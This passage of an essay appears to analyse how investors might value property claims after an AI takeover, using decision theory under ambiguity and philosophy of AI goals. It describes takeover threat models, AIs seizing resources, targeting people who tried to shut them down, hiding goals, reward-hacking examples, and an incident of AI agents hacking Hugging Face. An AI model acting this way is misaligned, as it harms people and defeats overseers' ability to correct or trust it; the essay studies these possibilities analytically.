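An AI hostile to particular people could stop them from collecting what they own. It might target those who tried to shut it down, or officials who could organize resistance. Thompson expects self-interest to prevent pointless cruelty, because injured people produce less, but this offers no protection against an AI that wants to injure them. For its targets, *k* would be near zero whatever they had bought. Shares and land would be especially poor choices because public or company records name their owners, while an AI might overlook a hidden stock of food or coins.

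Everyone else's prospects would depend on the AI's other goals. If it targeted one person in ten and honored 60% of other people's claims, an investor who couldn't tell whether they would be a target should set *k* at 54%. Someone who works on AI security should probably set it lower.

### What might keep its value

The ratings in the table are rough judgments based on these arguments. "Partial" means *k* could fall on either side of the 25% threshold. "Stores" are food, tools and coins that people hold themselves.

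| What the AI wants | Collection probability | Shares | Land | Stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, with no use for people | Near zero | Worthless | Lost | Useful briefly, if at all |
| Human output, while people are worth their land and energy | Partial | Pay only what the AI allows | Some value if people still work it | Some value, but large stocks invite seizure |
| Human output, after people stop being worth their land and energy | Near zero | Worthless | Lost | Useful briefly, if at all |
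| To keep rules or promises for their own sake | High | Probably keep paying | Keeps its value and may gain | Safe, but less useful than income |
| To harm particular people, including the investor | Near zero | Lost | Lost | Useful only if hidden |
| To harm particular people, but not the investor | Anywhere from near zero to high | Depends on its other goals | Depends on its other goals | Depends on its other goals |

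## Why no particular AI goal can be singled out

Shares and land would serve an investor well under an AI that followed rules for their own sake, but badly under most other goals. Nobody knows enough about AI goals to predict with confidence which one the AI will have, and an investor who prepares for the wrong one can end up worse off than if they had not prepared at all.

### Intelligence does not fix goals

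In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, which is as useful for counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay as for curing disease. Bostrom thinks simple goals like sand-counting would be easier to build into an AI than human values.

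In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues that a very intelligent AI could keep the goal of making paperclips. He is replying to two philosophers who argued roughly that such an AI would notice that paperclips aren't worth the trouble. Häggström imagines an AI with this goal considering whether to care about ecosystems instead. It can judge the switch only by the number of paperclips that would result. Switching would usually mean fewer, so it keeps its goal.

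Häggström allows that this reasoning fails if an objective morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and knowing it compels the agent to obey. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and he is sceptical. Even if all three were true, people might not be safe. He recalls Bostrom's suggestion that the true morality might be to maximize pleasure, in which case an AI that obeyed it would turn human bodies into whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

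Bostrom explains in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of goals and intelligence are logically possible, not which are easy to build. The thesis removes one reason to expect a kind AI, but it doesn't imply that an AI is as likely to value counting grains of sand as to be kind.

### The price of a wrong guess

Suppose an investor thinks the AI is equally likely to keep rules for their own sake, to want what people produce, or to be hostile to large owners. Putting everything into registered shares and land is a goal-specific preparation, suited to an AI that keeps rules. Under the other two goals, the investor loses the money, and the public records may mark them as a target. A modest store of food and tools is a general preparation, which helps a little under each goal. The payoffs below are in invented units of welfare.

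| What the AI wants | Chance | Shares and land | Food and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| To keep rules | 1/3 | +6 | +1 |
| Human output | 1/3 | −3 | +1 |
| To harm large owners | 1/3 | −3 | +1 |
| **Average** | | **0** | **+1** |

The tailored preparation has by far the best single result, but on average it achieves nothing. If *q* is the probability of a rule-keeping AI, tailoring is better only when

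6*q* − 3(1 − *q*) > 1,

which means *q* must exceed 4/9, or about 44%. The general formula for the threshold is

(gain from the general preparation + loss if wrong) ÷ (gain if right + loss if wrong).

The threshold falls when a wrong guess costs little. In the running example, buying the 5-cent claim on a takeover that people survive gains the investor 15 cents if the AI is certain to honor it and loses 5 cents if it is certain not to. The formula again gives a threshold of 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. A small purchase of claims can therefore make sense at odds too low to justify rebuilding a whole portfolio around one goal.

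### Pascal's wager and its many gods

Some people would prepare for an unlikely goal anyway because so much is at stake. Blaise Pascal reasoned this way about God. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, he held that belief is a good bet even if God's existence is unlikely, because the possible benefits are so vast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* (2008) finds at least three such arguments in one paragraph of his *Pensées*. The famous one is that if heaven is infinitely good, even a tiny chance of it is worth more than any finite sacrifice.

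The many-gods objection is that Pascal considered only one god. If a rival god offers an infinite reward to its own worshippers, the same arithmetic supports worshipping the rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master" who punishes those who bet on him and rewards those who don't. Defenders of Pascal reply that one should still choose some god and hope for the best. But an infinite reward might come from something indifferent to belief, such as a supreme pleasure machine, and then worship would have no advantage. Duncan says in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that perhaps most people consider the objection decisive, though he disputes an ambitious version of it.

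AI goals can cancel out in the same way. An investor might try to please a future AI by helping to build it. One AI might reward its helpers, but another might get rid of them because they could also build a rival. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the AI rewards its helpers, in which case the investor gains 6,000, and that helping otherwise loses 3. The average gain is about 3, which beats the food and tools. But if there is also a 0.1% chance that the AI gets rid of its helpers, and the investor then loses 6,000, the average becomes a loss of about 3. If that second chance is only half as large, the average is almost exactly zero. The decision therefore depends on the relative odds of two extremely unlikely goals, and nobody can estimate those odds.

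The investor still has an easier problem than Pascal, because these gains and losses are finite, so good evidence that one goal was much more likely than the other would settle the question. With infinite rewards, such evidence wouldn't help, since a 1% chance and a 50% chance of an infinite reward both have infinite expected value.

In Miller's comparison of small investors' hopes of steering the future to Pascal's wager, the investor's influence is tiny, but the outcome might be fairly likely. Häggström writes that he is "not in the business of making Pascal's Wager-type arguments". He puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%, and a risk that large deserves attention without appealing to infinite stakes.

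But Häggström's estimate covers every AI goal that could end in catastrophe. If we divide it equally among 100 such goals, each has a probability of 0.1%. So someone can reasonably worry about AI as a whole and still make Pascal's mistake when preparing for one particular AI.

### Equal odds depend on the list

An investor with no reason to favor any goal might give them all the same probability. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. It works well for a fair die, which always has six faces, but there is no fixed number of possible AI goals.

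Suppose the investor considers only whether the AI would honor claims, and gives yes and no equal odds. Then *k* is 50%, and a claim that costs 5 cents is worth 10 cents. The investor then lists ten possible goals, gives each equal odds, and finds that the AI would honor claims under only one of them. Now *k* is 10%, and the same claim is worth 2 cents. The investor buys only if *k* is above 25%, so the decision has changed from buying to not buying, even though the investor has learned nothing about AI.

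A more careful list has the same problem. Suppose each of the six rows in the earlier table of what might keep its value is equally likely. If "partial" means a *k* of 30%, "high" means 90%, and the row with the widest range gets 50%, the average is about 28%, just enough for the investor to buy. But the row for an AI with no use for people could easily be split into three, for AIs that want paperclips, computers and energy. The average then drops to 21%, and the investor shouldn't buy.

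Listing every goal separately wouldn't help, because any goal on the list can be divided further. An AI could want steel paperclips or brass ones, and a rule-keeping AI could follow Swiss law or the law of Delaware. Anyone who dislikes the answer can therefore change it by dividing the goals on one side more finely. Averaging 50% and 10% to get 30% just applies the principle again, this time to the two lists.

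### What many goals have in common

The list would matter less if AIs with very different goals behaved alike, and Bostrom argues that in some ways they would. His reason, which he calls the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain things are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

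Even an AI with a modest goal could use a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the AI keeps going if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. Resources in space could also become very easy to obtain, because a single self-copying probe could gradually settle much of the observable universe.

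If most AIs wanted people's land and energy, *k* would be low under most goals, and the investor wouldn't need to know which goal the AI had. But Bostrom adds that an AI with equally powerful rivals might find that expansion isn't worth the effort or that the resources are already taken.

Critics accept that power is useful but doubt that this tells us how AIs will behave. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are often treated as one: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will therefore pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that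 a country can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

These examples rely on agents that care at least a little about others, and an AI might not. But they do show that the usefulness of resources isn't enough to predict that an AI will seize them, because that also depends on the drawbacks of seizing them and on the AI's other goals.

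### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests how much instrumental convergence can predict when nothing is known about the AI's goals. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He assumes that no future is more likely than any other to appeal to her, that she is as likely to like a future more than average as to like it less than average by the same amount, and that how much she likes one future is independent of how much she likes another.

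In a one-off decision, Sia is then as likely to prefer one act as any other. For every set of desires that makes seizing property better than leaving it alone, there is an equally likely set that reverses the order. If those were Sia's only two options, the investor would again put the chance of seizure at 50%.

Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or faces a series of decisions. She tends to choose acts with more predictable results, to keep her own desires, and to prefer acts that leave her more choices later. He illustrates the third with a game that offers a different prize each day and ends when she takes one. She will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize is unlikely to be better than all the later ones.

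The same reasoning could apply to property. Suppose leaving it alone leads to one future, while seizing it lets Sia choose among nine others. If all ten are equally likely to be her favorite, there is only a 10% chance that she leaves property alone. The investor's 10% now comes from counting the AI's options instead of the goals on a list. That is better in principle, but it still requires a way to count the options, and Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions a superintelligence might face.

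The bias towards later choices is also different from a drive to survive or get rich. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette that, if she survives, offers the same choice again. She is more likely to play because playing can lead to more choices. Removing people might leave her with fewer choices to make, since other agents often force decisions on us. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false".

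Southan, Ward and Semler question one of the parts that Gallow keeps, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rational pursuit of a goal doesn't require an agent to preserve it. If they are right, an AI that began by honoring investors' claims might later stop, which matters to anyone counting on decades of dividends.

### Power that depends on the goal

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives instrumental convergence somewhat more credit. It treats power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, including the probabilities the agent can give them. If one position allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

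Real choices are rarely so clear, because almost every act rules something out. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can predict every choice when the goals are unknown. His proof compares two kinds of power over ten possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the chance of a good outcome for two agents.

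| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Makes one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are good | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good | 11% | 25% |

An agent that objects to only one outcome wants protection from it, while an agent that is satisfied by only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it. We can't say which option an agent would consider more powerful without knowing which kind of agent it is.

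The problem shrinks as an agent gets close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. An agent that only maximizes how well its goals are achieved can do no better than this, so it will usually take the opportunity unless it would have to give up a lot or its situation is already very good. A takeover would give an AI nearly this much power, so instrumental convergence is a better guide to how a single AI that could control everything would behave than to how one AI among many would.

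But this predicts that the AI would take control, which *k* already assumes. An AI that could delete every share register could also leave them alone. Tarsney notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's, at least when they want the same things or defer to each other. Land and energy are harder to share, because sunlight that runs the AI's computers can't also grow wheat. Records of ownership might therefore survive more often than the goods their owners could buy, and losing those goods would still lower *k*.

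Tarsney observes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. An investor deciding whether to buy the 5-cent claim has a different threshold. If there were also a 50% chance that the AI would honor claims after taking over, the investor would have a good reason to buy, even though the prospect would be terrible for humanity.

### Training leaves a mark

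Gallow and Tarsney use random goals to represent ignorance, and neither claims that real AIs get their goals at random. Companies train AIs to do particular things, which gives an investor some information about the AIs' goals even when the training goes wrong.

Thorstad collects several examples of such mistakes. Designers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but was rewarded for the red block's height, so it stood the red block on end and let it fall. An agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent that harvested trees learned to cut them down as fast as possible, and deforested its new surroundings.

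These systems were all simple, but each pursued something close to what its designers had rewarded. A superintelligence trained to work for companies might likewise value something close to profit, approval or following instructions. This is a reason to give rule-keeping goals more weight than they would get in an arbitrary list of goals, but not to expect safety, because a goal close to the intended one can still be deadly. Thorstad cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI that must cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumors so that it can test more drugs.

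Thorstad doubts that more capable systems would make such crude mistakes. For his 2026 paper, he put Russell's example to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He told it to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors. It refused, explaining that its aim was to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. It also rejected hoarding keys, because the game gave points for opening chests.

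The answers show that the model, unlike the tomato agent, understands what people mean by such instructions. They are weaker evidence about what a model would do with real power, since the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong.

Evidence about ordinary models is also a better guide to the chance of a takeover than to what would follow one. Suppose 90% of the superintelligences that companies might build would respect property. If 1% of these and 20% of the rest took control, only 31% of takeovers would involve an AI that respected property. If 40% of the rest took control, the figure would be 18%. Good results from training could therefore make a takeover much less likely and still leave *k* below 25%, because training would have failed on most of the AIs that took control.

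### Promises made before a takeover

An AI might also change its own goals to win other people's trust. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that wants paperclips and whose programmers can still switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once they could no longer switch it off. So it rewrites its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and later gives weight to the rest of humanity too. The programmers might still suspect a trick, so it then makes its goals easier for people to read. Because its goals have changed, it no longer wants to overpower everyone by the time it is able to.

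This gives rule-keeping goals a further advantage, because an AI that truly values its promises can strike better bargains. The advantage exists only if the AI needs something from others and they can see at least part of its goals. Miller and his co-authors accept that neither argument for goal change applies to an AI that is by far the most powerful agent. Such an AI would have no reason to trade away its goals, and any goal would again be possible.

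If many AIs were competing fiercely to survive, however, each might give up a little of its original goal to become a more attractive ally, until they all had nearly the same goal. But they would be trying to appeal to one another, so people with nothing to offer them might not benefit.

### Which goals deserve more weight

Instrumental convergence justifies giving extra weight to AIs that want people's land and energy, especially if a single AI gains nearly absolute power. How much extra weight is a guess, because Gallow's results depend on the AI's options and Tarsney gives almost no probabilities. Training and bargaining make AIs that follow rules or keep promises more likely, particularly if the AIs gain power slowly and need human cooperation while doing so. These arguments give little reason to expect an AI hostile to particular people, unless those people could threaten its plans.

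An AI that gathers resources and has no use for people perhaps has the best chance of passing 44%, but no tailored preparation would help against it. Shares and land would pay off under a rule-keeping AI, but the case for expecting one is weaker. Bargaining would produce such an AI only if it gained power slowly, needed other people's trust, let them see its goals, and made promises that covered ordinary shareholders. Even if each condition independently had a 75% chance, the chance of all four holding would be only 32%. At those odds, the investor should buy the 5-cent claim but not stake everything on shares and land.

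## How uncertainty about the AI's goals changes the decision

An investor who doesn't know what a superintelligence would want can't precisely estimate the probability of collecting. Four conditions with a 75% chance each gave a 32% probability that the AI honors ordinary shareholders' claims. Nobody's guesses about AI are accurate to within 5 percentage points, and lowering each chance to 70% reduces that probability to 24%, so the 5-cent claim on a takeover that people survive no longer passes the 25% test.

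It makes more sense to start with a range for *k*, say from 0, if the AI honors no claims, to 0.6. The claim is still worth 0.2*k* dollars and costs 5 cents. These numbers are invented, so the results are illustrations rather than estimates.

### Why a wide range need not matter

Suppose one investor is sure that *k* is 0.3, a second thinks it is either 0 or 0.6 with equal odds, and a third thinks every value from 0 to 0.6 is equally likely. All three put the chance of collecting after a takeover at 30%, so the claim is worth 6 cents to each of them, a gain of 1 cent. Under expected utility, which weights each outcome by its probability, the case for a small purchase depends only on the average of *k*.

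The spread of possible payouts does affect how much to buy. Suppose the household with logarithmic utility that spends $80,000 today and would have $16,000 after a takeover divides its purchase among many separate claims. If each claim had an independent 30% chance of paying, the household would collect about 30% of the total and should buy claims on $10,700. If the AI were equally likely to honor 60% of claims or none, the household should buy claims on $5,300. If the AI had a 30% chance of honoring all the claims and would otherwise honor none, the household should buy claims on $3,200, at a cost of $160. The household should buy less when the claims are more likely to pay together, because it would receive more money at once and each additional dollar would help it less.

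### When mild takeovers are the ones that pay

So far, *m*, the marginal value of a dollar, has been 5 whatever the AI's goals are. But those goals determine both whether the AI honors claims and how people live under it.

Suppose takeovers with survivors come in two equally likely kinds. In the mild kind, *m* is 2 and the AI honors 60% of claims. In the harsh kind, *m* is 8 and it honors none. The average *k* is still 0.3 and the average *m* is still 5, but the claim is now worth

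0.04 × (½ × 0.6 × 2 + ½ × 0 × 8) = 0.024,

or 2.4 cents, and the investor should refuse it. Even if the mild AI honored every claim, the value would reach only 4 cents. A much weaker link is enough to reverse the decision. If *m* is 4 in the half where claims pay and 6 in the other, the claim is worth 4.8 cents, just under its price.

The link can also be reversed, for example for wage earners if an AI that keeps contracts outbids them for land and energy. If *m* were 8 where the AI honored 60% of claims and 2 where it honored none, the claim would be worth 9.6 cents.

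The first pattern seems more common, because an AI that wants people's land and energy would take their property and their livelihoods together. So multiplying an average *k* by an average *m* probably overstates the value of the hedge. The investor should instead estimate *k* and *m* for each goal, multiply them, and then average the products.

### Ellsberg's urns

Taking an average assumes that the investor can attach a weight to each possible *k*. In the theory that the statistician Savage (1972) set out in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, people who obey his axioms choose as though they had a definite probability for every event. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) described choices that break this pattern.

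One of Ellsberg's examples uses two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and the second holds exactly 50 of each. You win $100 if you draw the color you bet on. Most people don't mind which color they bet on, but they would rather draw from the second urn, whether betting on red or black. No set of probabilities fits these choices, because red and black in the first urn would each need a chance below one half, and the two chances must add up to 1.

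His other example comes closer to the investor's problem. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Under Savage's sure-thing principle, adding yellow to both bets should not change which one people prefer. People seem to want a known chance, which is one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow". The chance of black could be anything from 0 to two thirds, much like the range for *k*.

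Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, but he cites a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman that strongly supports them. He also reports that several people who had believed in the axioms, including Savage, stood by their choices after thinking them over. He attributes the behavior to ambiguity, which arises when information about the odds is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. An investor faces ambiguity when they can narrow the probability only to a range and have little confidence in any single number within it. Information about the goals of a future superintelligence is scanty, unreliable and conflicting.

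### Buying at the average

An investor who takes 0.3 as the best guess and ignores the rest of the range buys the claim. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) explains the argument for relying on a single best guess, which is that anyone who follows a set of reasonable axioms must choose as though maximizing expected utility.

The weak point is the guess, because changing it from 0.3 to 0.24 is enough to reverse the decision. Dividing the list of possible AI goals differently can move the average much further than that. Ellsberg also imagines a decision-maker whose best estimate might change almost hourly with mood. In a passage Ellsberg quotes, Savage himself complained that his theory did nothing to clarify the vague idea that we feel surer of some probabilities than of others.

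### Planning for the worst *k*

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) proposes a rule for people who have a set of probabilities and no way to choose among them. They calculate each act's expected utility under every probability in the set, then choose the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. The rule fits both of Ellsberg's examples, because a bet on black could have no chance of winning, while a bet on red has a one-in-three chance.

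If *k* is 0, the claim loses 5 cents. Buying nothing loses nothing at any *k*, so the investor refuses.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms, one of which captures the appeal of combining bets whose unknowns offset each other. Suppose a second claim also costs 5 cents but pays with probability 0.6 − *k*, because it does well under the AIs that ignore the first claim. Either claim alone might be worthless, but the pair costs 10 cents and is worth 12 whatever *k* is, so the cautious investor buys both. Nobody sells such a pair, though registered shares and a hidden store of coins might come close.

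Savage thought an older version of the rule, based only on the worst outcome, was untenable. He imagined someone with a ladder that might be defective. Using it means a loss of 10 units from injury if it is defective and a gain of 1 unit if it is sound. A new ladder costs 1 unit. A person who plans for the worst outcome throws the old ladder away, however many tests suggest that it is sound.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's version is less rigid, because evidence can narrow the set of probabilities. But as long as the range includes 0, the investor must refuse the claim even at a tenth of a cent. If the bottom of the range rose to 0.26, the investor should buy at 5 cents. The decision depends only on the lowest *k* that the investor takes seriously, and that number is as hard to defend as the average.

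Ellsberg anticipated the further complaint that the rule counts bad possibilities twice, since the best guess already includes them. He answered that people who know their best guess is unreliable may reasonably want protection in case it is wrong. His own rule gives part of the weight to the best guess and the rest to the worst case. Here, buying gains 1 cent under the best guess and loses 5 cents in the worst case, so the investor buys only if the best guess gets more than five sixths of the weight.

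### Limiting regret

Savage preferred to compare each result with the best the person could have done by knowing the truth. He called the shortfall "loss", but most later writers call it regret. His minimax rule is to choose the act whose greatest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose the investor can buy any fraction of one claim. If *k* turns out to be 0, buying nothing would have been best, and buying a whole claim brings a regret of 5 cents. If *k* turns out to be 0.6, the claim was worth 12 cents, and buying nothing brings a regret of 7 cents. For a fraction *x*, the two regrets are 5*x* and 7(1 − *x*). They are equal when *x* is 7/12, so the investor buys about 58% of a claim and can't regret more than about 2.9 cents.

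The rule takes no account of how likely each *k* is. Savage's example is an even-money bet, in the 1950s, that the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. A person following the rule would toss a coin to decide how to bet, although almost anyone would have bet against obsolescence.

Another common objection, which Herman Chernoff raised in 1954, is that adding an option nobody takes can change which of the other options is chosen. Savage compares this to a customer who switches from chicken to duck on learning that the butcher also has geese. This can also happen to an investor who can buy only whole claims. The amounts below are in cents.

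| Option | Result if *k* is 0 | Result if *k* is 0.6 | Greatest regret without the coins | Greatest regret with the coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the claim | −5 | +7 | 5 | 9 |
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Hide some coins | +4 | −6 | – | 13 |

The investor buys the claim when the coins aren't on offer, but buys nothing and refuses the coins when they are. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) works through a similar case and observes that this kind of reversal never happens under the worst-case rule. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) defends the regret rule by arguing that such reversals never lead to a dominated choice, meaning one that some other option would match or beat in every state. This fairly answers the objection that the rule wastes money, but it doesn't justify ignoring the odds.

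Savage defended the rule only as "at best a rule of thumb", and found it most acceptable when it keeps the greatest possible regret far below that of other acts. Here the improvement is modest: the rule limits regret to 2.9 cents, compared with 5 or 7 cents for the other acts.

### How the price changes the answer

The disagreement between the rules depends partly on the price.

| Price of the claim | Average *k* | Worst *k* | Least regret | Weight on the best guess needed under Ellsberg's rule |
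|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | Buy | Refuse | Buy 83% | One third |
| 5 cents | Buy | Refuse | Buy 58% | Five sixths |
| 10 cents | Refuse | Refuse | Buy 17% | No weight is enough |

Ellsberg's compromise seems the most useful, because it makes investors state how far they trust their own guess. Buying at 5 cents requires giving a guess of 0.3 five sixths of the weight. Nothing known about AI goals justifies that, so refusing looks wiser, even before allowing for any link between *k* and *m*. At 2 cents the purchase is easy to defend. The stakes also matter, since Ellsberg's cautious decision-maker would follow a best guess when betting pennies, and a household that spends $160 on claims isn't risking much more.

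### Why caution can argue against a hedge

The most cautious investor refuses to hedge, because a hedge can fail. If a takeover happens and the claim they bought isn't paid, they have also lost the price of the claim, so they end up slightly worse off than if they had bought nothing.

Peter and Ying (2017), in *Optimal Insurance Demand when Contract Nonperformance Risk is Perceived as Ambiguous*, study the same problem in ordinary insurance. Their buyer knows the chance of a loss but is unsure how likely the insurer is to pay. A buyer who dislikes ambiguity acts as though non-payment were more likely than the best estimate suggests, and so buys less cover than someone who knew the chance of payment exactly. The stronger the dislike, the less they buy. Peter and Ying also cite earlier work showing that the same dislike makes people buy more cover when the chance of the loss itself is unclear.

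Ambiguity about the danger of a takeover is likewise a reason to buy protection, but ambiguity about whether the protection works is a reason not to. Suppose *k* is known to be 0.3, but the chance of a takeover with survivors could be anything from 2% to 6%. The cautious investor plans for 6%, which makes the claim worth 9 cents. If *k* could also be 0, the claim might be worthless whatever the chance of a takeover, so the same investor doesn't buy it.

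### The value of waiting

The investor may not have to decide today. Suppose the investor will later learn whether *k* is 0 or 0.6, which are equally likely, and the claim will still cost 5 cents then. An investor who waits can buy if *k* is 0.6 and gain 7 cents, or keep the money if *k* is 0. Waiting is worth 3.5 cents on average, compared with 1 cent for buying now. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

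| Choice | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Buy now | 1 cent |
| Wait for conclusive news, at an unchanged price | 3.5 cents |
| Wait for news that is right 75% of the time | 2 cents |
| Wait, but good news doubles the price | 1 cent |
| Wait, but a quarter of the takeover risk comes before the news | 2 cents |
| Wait, but half of the takeover risk comes before the news | 0.5 cents |

If the price doubles after good news, the investor gains only 2 cents half of the time, so waiting has no advantage. This is a serious possibility for shares and land, because other buyers would hear the same news. It matters less for goods whose prices hardly depend on AI, such as tools or tinned food.

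Waiting also fails if the takeover comes before the news. It beats buying now only if less than about 42% of the takeover risk falls before the news arrives, so an investor who expects to learn *k* only from the takeover itself gains nothing by waiting. The news must also be about what an AI would do once in control. Good behavior from ordinary models is weak evidence of that. A long record of capable AIs keeping bargains they could safely have broken would be better evidence.

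Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that treating Ellsberg's ambiguity-averse choices as rational leads to behavior most economists would call absurd, including an aversion to information. In the three-color urn, for example, suppose someone bets on "black or yellow", and a bystander offers to reveal whether the ball is yellow before the bet becomes final. If it isn't, the choice is between red and black, and this person would now switch to red. But planning to switch whenever the ball isn't yellow is the same as betting on "red or yellow", which they had turned down, so they may prefer not to be told.

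Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that refusing information in this way is a reasonable trade-off, because it keeps the person committed to a plan they prefer. The regret rule can also lead to inconsistent decisions over time, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) develops a version designed to stay consistent as information arrives. Neither problem should concern someone considering a single 5-cent claim. A worst-case investor would refuse the claim today anyway, and so loses nothing by receiving new information.

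### Which responses depend on the AI's goals

The table ranks the possible responses, starting with the one that depends most on what the AI wants.

| Response | Dependence | What the AI's goals change |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and land held for life after a takeover | Almost complete | Whether they pay anything |
| General preparation | Partial | How long it helps, and whether the AI takes it |
| Prevention | Moderate | How much harm it averts |
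| Puts | Slight | Whether a warning crisis comes first |
| AI shares held against displacement | Very slight | Almost nothing, since no takeover has happened |
| Earlier spending | None once the money is spent | Only how much the investor would have gained by saving |

General preparation does well under two of the three decision rules. In the earlier comparison of three equally likely AIs, food and tools (a gain of 1 under each) beat shares and land (a gain of 6 under the rule-keeping AI and a loss of 3 under the other two) both on average and in the worst case. An investor who minimized regret would still put about 56% of the money into shares and land, because minimizing regret does not take into account that the chance of a rule-keeping AI is only one in three. The assumed gain of 1 under every goal is generous, though, since food and tools would help only briefly against an AI that wanted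 people's land and energy.

Puts pay before a takeover, while *k* is still close to 1, so the ambiguity is mostly about the danger. Suppose the yearly chance of a deep crash is between 0 and 3%, a put pays 20 times its cost, and *m* is 3. At the average chance of 1.5%, $1 of puts is worth 90 cents, and the investor should refuse. A cautious investor plans for 3%, which makes the first few dollars of puts worth $1.80 each, and should buy some. That changes if the alternative to a crash is a sudden takeover by an AI that hid its goals, instead of an ordinary year, because the worst case then has no crash and the puts are useless in it.

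For AI shares, *k* is also close to 1 in displacement, but today's shareholders might not get the gains. As in Peter and Ying's model, this doubt is a reason to buy fewer shares. An investor shouldn't pay extra for AI shares in the hope that they would still pay out after a takeover, because that payout depends almost entirely on the AI's goals.

The choice between spending and saving depends less on the AI's goals than one might expect. In the running example, a dollar of government bonds was worth $1.31, assuming bonds paid nothing after a takeover. If they had a *k* of 0.6 after a takeover with survivors, that dollar would be worth $1.43. If every takeover killed everyone, it would still be worth $1.31. An investor with these beliefs should therefore save regardless of the AI's goals, and only a much higher overall chance of takeover would change that.

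Prevention has value under every goal that would harm people, and is worth most in the harsh cases where claims fail. For the household with logarithmic utility, avoiding a one-percentage-point chance of 30 years under the AI is worth about $17,000 in the mild kind of takeover and $50,000 in the harsh kind, before any discount for delay. The average is about $33,000, compared with $39,000 when *m* was always 5. Allowing *m* to vary also cut the value of the claim, from 6 cents to 2.4 cents.

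The effects of prevention are also ambiguous. A donor who plans for the worst case and thinks safety research might achieve nothing would refuse to fund it, just as the worst-case investor refuses the claim. How well some preventive measures work also depends on the AI's goals. For example, paying an AI not to rebel works best if the AI is risk-averse.
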